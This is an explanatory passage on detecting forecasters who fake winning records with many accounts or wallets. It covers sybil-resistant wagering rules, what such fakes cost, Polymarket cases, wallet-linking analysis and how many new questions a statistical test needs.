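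Lambert and colleagues prove that, apart from scaling the payments down, only one smooth wagering rule treats everyone alike, pays more to forecasts closer to the true probability, is unaffected when someone splits a stake, and works the same in any currency. This is the rule above with the Brier score, and organizers can still build on it. *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms* (2018) proves that if a wagering rule gives people no reason to split their stakes, they still have none when the organizer pairs people at random and applies the rule to each pair. *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (2012) has a version for markets where people forecast one after another. In that version, a trader never gains by dividing a budget among several names that trade in succession.

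Adding prize money from outside can weaken the protection. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (Raja, Pinson and colleagues, 2022) combines the wagering rule with a bonus from a buyer, such as a wind-power company that wants better forecasts of its output. Only sellers who do better than the buyer's own forecast share the bonus. The paper proves that submitting a forecast under several names doesn't raise the total payment, but this result covers only identical forecasts. A seller could submit different forecasts under different names and collect part of the bonus with whichever one turns out right, and the wrong ones would lose no bonus. If the bonus is large compared with the stakes, the seller could gain more from it than they lose on the wagers.

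The stakes must also be the forecaster's own money. Many sites give every new account some play money, so a person with 1,000 accounts has 1,000 times as much to bet. The proof assumes that adding names doesn't change a person's total stake, which is false when new accounts come with free money. Prizes for the largest play-money balances also bring back the problems of winner-take-all contests. Witkowski and colleagues note that an organizer can instead draw one winner at random, with each account's chance of winning proportional to its balance. Splitting a balance across accounts then gains nothing, as long as new accounts start with zero.

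### What a perfect betting record costs

Under weighted-score wagering, a swindler can still get a perfect record by accepting some losses. Suppose that 1,024 accounts cover every possible sequence of outcomes for ten even-odds events. Each account stakes $1 per round on a forecast of 0% or 100% and drops out after its first miss, so together they stake $2,046. Against honest forecasters who say 50%, the accounts lose at most 25 cents per dollar staked, so a perfect record costs no more than about $512, or about $5 if the site allows one-cent stakes.

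Faking the record is even cheaper in an ordinary betting market, which doesn't penalize contradictory bets. At even odds, the winner of a $1 bet gains what the loser gives up, so a person who takes both sides loses only the fees. If the 1,024 accounts placed their $1 bets in a market with a 1% fee, the record would cost about $20.

The swindler can make the record more impressive by reinvesting the winnings. Suppose the swindler puts $1 in each of 1,024 wallets, gives each wallet a different sequence of ten answers, and has it bet everything each time. In the first round, 512 wallets double their money and 512 lose everything. After ten rounds, one wallet has won ten bets in a row and holds all the money that is left. The wallets can bet against one another, so the swindler needs no outside bettors.

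Without fees, the last wallet would hold $1,024 and the record would cost nothing. If the market takes 1% of the money in each round, the last wallet holds $1,024 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ $926, so the record costs about $98. That is far less than the $5,120 the swindler would pay on a register that charges $5 per account.

People often trust a betting record more than a list of predictions, because the bettor had money at risk. A visitor to this wallet's page would see $1 turn into $926 in ten bets, and every transaction would be genuine. Checking profits instead of the number of correct calls doesn't help, because the same selection produced both.

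The size of the first bet is more informative. The fee takes the same share of the money however much each wallet starts with, so a record that starts with a larger bet costs more to fake.

| Starting money in each wallet | Wins in a row | Money needed | Cost at a 1% fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 10 | $10.24 | $0.98 |
| $1 | 10 | $1,024 | $98 |
| $1,000 | 10 | $1,024,000 | $97,913 |
| 1 cent | 20 | $10,486 | $1,909 |
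| $1 | 20 | $1,048,576 | $190,938 |

A run of ten wins that began with a $1,000 bet is therefore much harder to fake than one that began with $1. But a reader who insists on large first bets will also dismiss honest forecasters who can't afford them. A large first bet gives no such protection in a market that charges no fees, because the swindler only has to borrow the money for ten rounds.

Both the market and the wagering rule make extra names unprofitable within the contest. The swindler with two names loses $25, and the one with 1,024 wallets loses $98. That may be enough for an organizer who only wants accurate forecasts and a fair division of the money. But if a perfect record brings in $100,000 from newsletter subscribers, as in the earlier example, the swindler still makes a large profit after losing $98. No rule for dividing the stakes can prevent this, because the subscribers' money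 comes from outside the contest.

The organizer can reduce the value of the advertisement by showing the owner's combined loss of $98 on the winning wallet's page. This requires knowing which wallets share an owner, but the organizer can calculate the correct payment for each wallet without knowing that.

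## Checking a record for hidden forecasts

Someone looking at a winning wallet usually has no organizer to add up the owner's losses elsewhere. Few forecasting sites follow the rules described so far, so readers have to investigate a record themselves. Five checks are worth making, in this order:

1. Confirm that the forecasts exist and predate the outcomes.
2. Find out how the record reached the reader.
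3. Ask for the controller's other identities and total number of forecasts.
4. Look for linked accounts that the controller didn't mention.
5. Run a fresh test, which is a new set of forecasts that the identity makes after its past success has singled it out.

The first four checks may take only an afternoon. The fresh test can take months, but it works even if the controller has hidden the other accounts well.

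### Bets that never happened

Polymarket is a prediction market that records its users' trades on a public blockchain. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal revealed that the company had paid mostly college-age creators to post videos of fake bets. *They Looked Like They Were Getting Rich on Polymarket* (Long, Ostroff and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,105 videos by ten creators. Of these, 778 showed bets, which totaled $1.9 million and were all fake. The creators had filmed the bets on near-perfect copies of Polymarket's website.

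In one video, a student seemed to win $100,000 because President Trump had said the word "McDonald's" in public in January. The clip of Trump was from two months earlier, and Polymarket's data showed that more than 50 accounts really made that bet and all of them lost. In all, 118 videos showed wins, and at least 69 of those bets would have lost. Polymarket then said it was auditing its promotional content, as CBS News reported in *Polymarket launches probe after Wall Street Journal report alleges deceptive marketing* (2026).

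A public ledger exposes this kind of fabrication. Anyone can look up Polymarket trades through the company's data feed or Dune Analytics, two of the tools the reporters described to Indicator, a publication about digital investigations. A reader should ask for the wallet's address and look up the bets there, without following links from the advertisement. One fake site used the address "poiymarket.com", which looks genuine when the "i" is capitalized.

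The ledger doesn't show whether a wallet was picked from many, even when all its bets are real. The owner of the wallet that turned $1 into $926 could send anyone its address, and all ten bets would be there with the right dates. The 1,023 losing wallets would be on the same ledger, but nothing on the winning wallet's page would point to them.

A ledger can also leave out a wallet's own losing bets. Polymarket matches buyers and sellers on its own servers and settles the trade on the blockchain shortly afterward. Shen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghosts of Polymarket*, found that some traders used this delay to cancel bets they had already lost. One wallet traded only in five-minute cryptocurrency markets, and 286 of its 287 settled positions won.

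This was the hidden-forecasts version of the trick, but the failed transactions stayed on the blockchain, where Shen and colleagues counted 120 cancellations in this wallet's markets. The wallet's trades also had timestamps from after the result was known, so they fail the first check. Polymarket has since blocked some of the methods, but cancellations continue.

### How the record arrived

A reader who came across an account by chance can take its record more seriously than one who saw it in an advertisement, as the dice examples showed. Polymarket's campaign relied on showing people whatever had caught on. A marketing firm paid people around the world to repost the creators' videos. Long and colleagues followed one video from April that had only 151 views by mid-May. Most of the reposts also got little attention, but one eventually went viral. A swindler with 1,000 personas could use the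 same method and let the public pick the winner, since people share correct forecasts and ignore the rest.

Leaderboards select even more strongly. Jia and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Profit Rankings*, ranked 1,541,104 Polymarket wallets by profit. About 69% lost money, and the top 1% made 89% of all gains. Under the earlier correction for many identities, a perfect run from the best of that many wallets would need 28 even-odds calls to keep the chance of a false alarm below 1%.

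High profits are also a poor guide to skill. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes a study in which Gomez-Cram and colleagues replayed each account's bets 10,000 times, choosing sides at random. Only 3.14% of accounts had made more than luck could easily explain, while another 29% had made money but did not pass that test. ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket* reports that only 12% of the most profitable accounts showed real skill.

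If a friend recommended the record, the reader should ask how the friend found it. A friend who followed the account before its winning streak is a much better source than one who saw it in a viral post.

### What to ask the controller

A reader can put three questions to the controller in writing:

- Under what other names, accounts or wallets have you forecast, including closed ones?
- How many forecasts have you made in total on these kinds of questions, and how many were right?
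- Have you sent different forecasts of the same event to different people?

If the controller admits to 40 accounts, the reader can judge the record as the best of 40. If the controller claims to have only one, the reader should keep the answer in case others are found later. Some honest forecasters will refuse to answer for privacy reasons. When a forecaster refuses, the reader should assume they have as many accounts as someone could easily have created on that site.

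A site's count of wallets doesn't show how many people use them. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that one person may use several Polymarket wallets and that several people may share one.

### Eight accounts and three events

Suppose Account 1 has correctly called three even-odds events, which turned out yes, no and yes. The reader then finds that the same wallet funded Account 1 and seven other accounts on the same evening.

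| Account | Event 1 (yes) | Event 2 (no) | Event 3 (yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Stopped |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Stopped |
| 5, 6, 7 and 8 | No | Stopped | Stopped |

Together, the accounts made 14 forecasts and got seven right. They split evenly on every event, first four against four, then two against two, then one against one. Independent guessers would split evenly on all three events about 5% of the time. Each of the other seven accounts also stopped after its first mistake. If ordinary users quit after a first mistake half the time, the chance that all seven would is 1 in 128. Both patterns would occur together by coincidence about once in 2,500 cases.

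The shared funding matters because it lets a reader identify the eight accounts before looking at their forecasts. If 3,000 people had answered the same three questions, a suspicious reader could probably search their forecasts and assemble a group like this around any winner. That would be the same mistake as being impressed by the best of 1,000 records.

A careful swindler can hide some of the signs by opening accounts on different days and posting a few more forecasts from the losing ones. But the accounts still have to disagree with one another, because the scam depends on covering different outcomes. If the swindler has real skill, the accounts may differ in only a few answers, so a reader should also look for near-copies that differ systematically.

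### Following the money and the habits

On a blockchain, investigators can often trace who funded a wallet. Shen and colleagues traced 24,539 wallets to one address that funded them all within five days. Of the 47,441 addresses they linked to cancelled bets, about 65% appeared in one failed trade and then went dormant. These attackers wanted to avoid losses, but a swindler could create large numbers of forecasting wallets in the same way.

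*ZAPs* (2026) describes a system that groups wallets by the address that first sent them money, then checks whether the wallets in each group behave unusually alike. The system first excluded 39 funders that were exchanges or bridges (services that move money between blockchains), because unrelated customers share them. This avoids many false accusations, but it also means that a swindler who funds each wallet through an exchange escapes detection. Most of the trails that Shen and colleagues followed ended at exchanges.

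Another approach is to compare how wallets behave. File compressors save space by storing repeated passages only once, so two wallet histories produced by the same script compress better together than two unrelated ones. *Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum* (Bartnicki and Chudziak, 2026) tested this on a mix of ordinary wallets, trading bots and known fake accounts. About 75% of the ten wallets most similar to each fake account were also fake, though they didn't necessarily have the same owner.

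About one match in four was therefore a false alarm, even though a third of the wallets in the sample were fake. If only 1% of a site's accounts were fake, a match that raised the odds by the same factor would be right only about 6% of the time. The method is better for finding accounts for a person to investigate than for deciding whom to ban.

Detectors trained on known cases can do better on similar ones. *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (2025) studied giveaways of crypto tokens, which attract people who use many wallets. Its detector found about 92% of the fake addresses, and its reported scores imply that about 94% of the addresses it flagged were fake. Forecasting sites have no comparable list of known swindlers for training a detector.

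### When unrelated accounts look alike

In January 2026 a viral post claimed that a crypto company's cofounder had funded a large winning bet on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The claim was based on the timing and size of payments between wallets. Bubblemaps, a blockchain analytics firm, applied the same assumptions and found about 20 other wallets that matched equally well, according to Whale Alert's *Bubblemaps refutes viral claim linking large Polymarket 'Yes' bet to WLFI cofounder* (2026). Anyone who proposes a link should count and report how many other accounts fit the same rule.

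In May, Bubblemaps flagged nine Polymarket accounts that it believed were connected. The accounts had won 98% of over 80 bets on US military action in the Iran conflict, making more than $2.4 million, as Quartz (2026) reported. Bubblemaps had linked four of the accounts to the other five by analyzing timing and size, and the money reportedly passed through exchanges into shared networks of wallets, according to CryptoDiffer's *Bubblemaps Uncovers Suspected Insider Trading Ring on Polymarket* (2026).

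Even if one person controls all nine accounts, this doesn't look like the many-names scam, which would need losing accounts to cover the other outcomes. Unless Bubblemaps missed a much larger group of losers, inside information is a more likely explanation.

AI also causes false alarms, because unrelated people who ask the same model will get similar forecasts. Even different companies' models tend to agree. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 is a perfect match. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more alike when they share a developer or a base design, and when they are more accurate.

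The 0.77 correlation probably overstates how similarly the models forecast. Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, so any surprising result pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. Two people who always say 50% would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had no connection to each other. A better method is to compare the forecasts themselves after subtracting the crowd's forecast on each question.

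Similar forecasts are weak evidence of this scam, because a swindler gains little from accounts that all give the same answer. A hundred accounts are much more suspicious if they share the same funding, opening date and writing style but keep giving opposite answers.

### How many new questions to ask

Readers can test an account by judging only its new forecasts, even if they don't know who controls it. They ignore the old record because it is the reason they noticed the account.

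How many questions does that take? Suppose the reader wants at most a 5% chance of passing a guesser and an 80% chance of passing someone who calls even-odds events correctly 70% of the time. The usual approximation gives

*n* ≈ [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.5)]² ≈ 36.5,

which rounds up to 37 questions. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on a standard bell curve that leave 5% and 20% of draws above them. The square roots measure how much luck affects each forecaster's result on a single question, and the bottom line is the difference between their hit rates.

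The pass mark is 24 correct answers out of 37. A guesser reaches it 4.9% of the time and the 70% forecaster reaches it 81% of the time. Detecting a smaller advantage takes many more questions, about 155 for a 60% forecaster compared with about 16 for an 80% forecaster.

The test also needs a few rules:

- The reader chooses the questions and fixes their number in advance, so the forecaster can't stop while ahead.
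- Each question should be close to even odds. If it isn't, the reader should score the forecaster against the market price.
- A missing answer counts as wrong.
- The forecaster enters every answer in a public or shared log before the closing date.

The last rule prevents a private version of the same trick. A swindler could offer 1,000 customers a test by letter and send each one a different set of random answers. About 50 customers would see the swindler pass.

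The questions must also be about separate events. Thirty-seven questions about one election may all depend on the same swing in the vote, so one lucky guess could get most of them right. Jia and Sun simulated this problem in a search for wallets with skilled owners. The rate of false discoveries was about 0.5% when their statistical test allowed for related events, but between 12.5% and 39.4% when it treated them as independent.

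Researchers have run similar tests on real accounts by splitting past bets into two sets. According to Nechepurenko, Gomez-Cram and colleagues found that 44% of the accounts that seemed skilled on one set of events also seemed skilled on the other. Luck alone would have produced only about 5%, so many of these accounts were probably skilled. But the study divided the events at random, so a method that had stopped working could still pass the test.

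*Whether Is Not When* (2026) used a stricter test on accounts that had profited from betting on when events would happen. It selected accounts by their results on the earlier half of the markets and checked them on the later half, where 22.5% of the selected accounts passed, compared with 9.0% of the others. Earlier success helped predict later success, but most of the selected accounts did not repeat it.

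### When a thousand people take the test

If 1,000 guessers take the 37-question test, about 50 will pass. A swindler can enter 1,000 accounts and advertise one that "passed an independent test". Passing is also weak evidence of skill when every applicant is honest. If 10 of 1,000 applicants are right 70% of the time and the rest are guessing, about 8 of the skilled forecasters and 49 of the guessers will pass, so only about one in seven of those who pass has any skill.

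To keep the chance that any guesser passes at 5%, the tester can again use the Bonferroni correction, dividing 5% by the number of candidates.

| Candidates | Pass mark out of 37 | Chance that a 70% forecaster passes | Questions needed to restore an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 81% | 37 |
| 10 | 27 | 42% | About 70 |
| 100 | 29 | 18% | About 105 |
| 1,000 | 31 | 4% | About 136 |

Raising the pass mark without adding questions would reject nearly every good forecaster. With 136 questions and a pass mark of 91, the chance that any of 1,000 guessers passes is less than 5%. Testing 1,000 times as many candidates therefore requires fewer than four times as many questions.

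The tester has to count everyone who enrolled before the first question, including those who dropped out after a bad start. Each retake counts as a new candidate. A guesser who can take the 37-question test 20 times has a 64% chance of passing at least once. If several organizations run tests, a controller can enter all of them and mention only the one it passed, so a reader should ask how many tests the controller has taken in total.

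A reader who tests a single account on new questions can count it as one candidate, even if the controller has 999 others, as long as the reader names the account before the first new question and the controller can't substitute another later. That count applies only to that reader. If 1,000 readers each test a different guesser, about 50 will see a pass, and those 50 are the most likely to tell others about their result.

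Testing in rounds saves effort but loses some good forecasters. Of 1,000 guessers, about 49 pass the first set of 37 questions, 2 or 3 also pass a second set of 37, and there is about an 11% chance that anyone passes all three. A forecaster who really is right 70% of the time has only a 53% chance of passing all three rounds, compared with about 81% on the single test of 136 questions. A tester who uses rounds should publish how many candidates started, because otherwise the final survivor's 111 answers would look like those of the only candidate.
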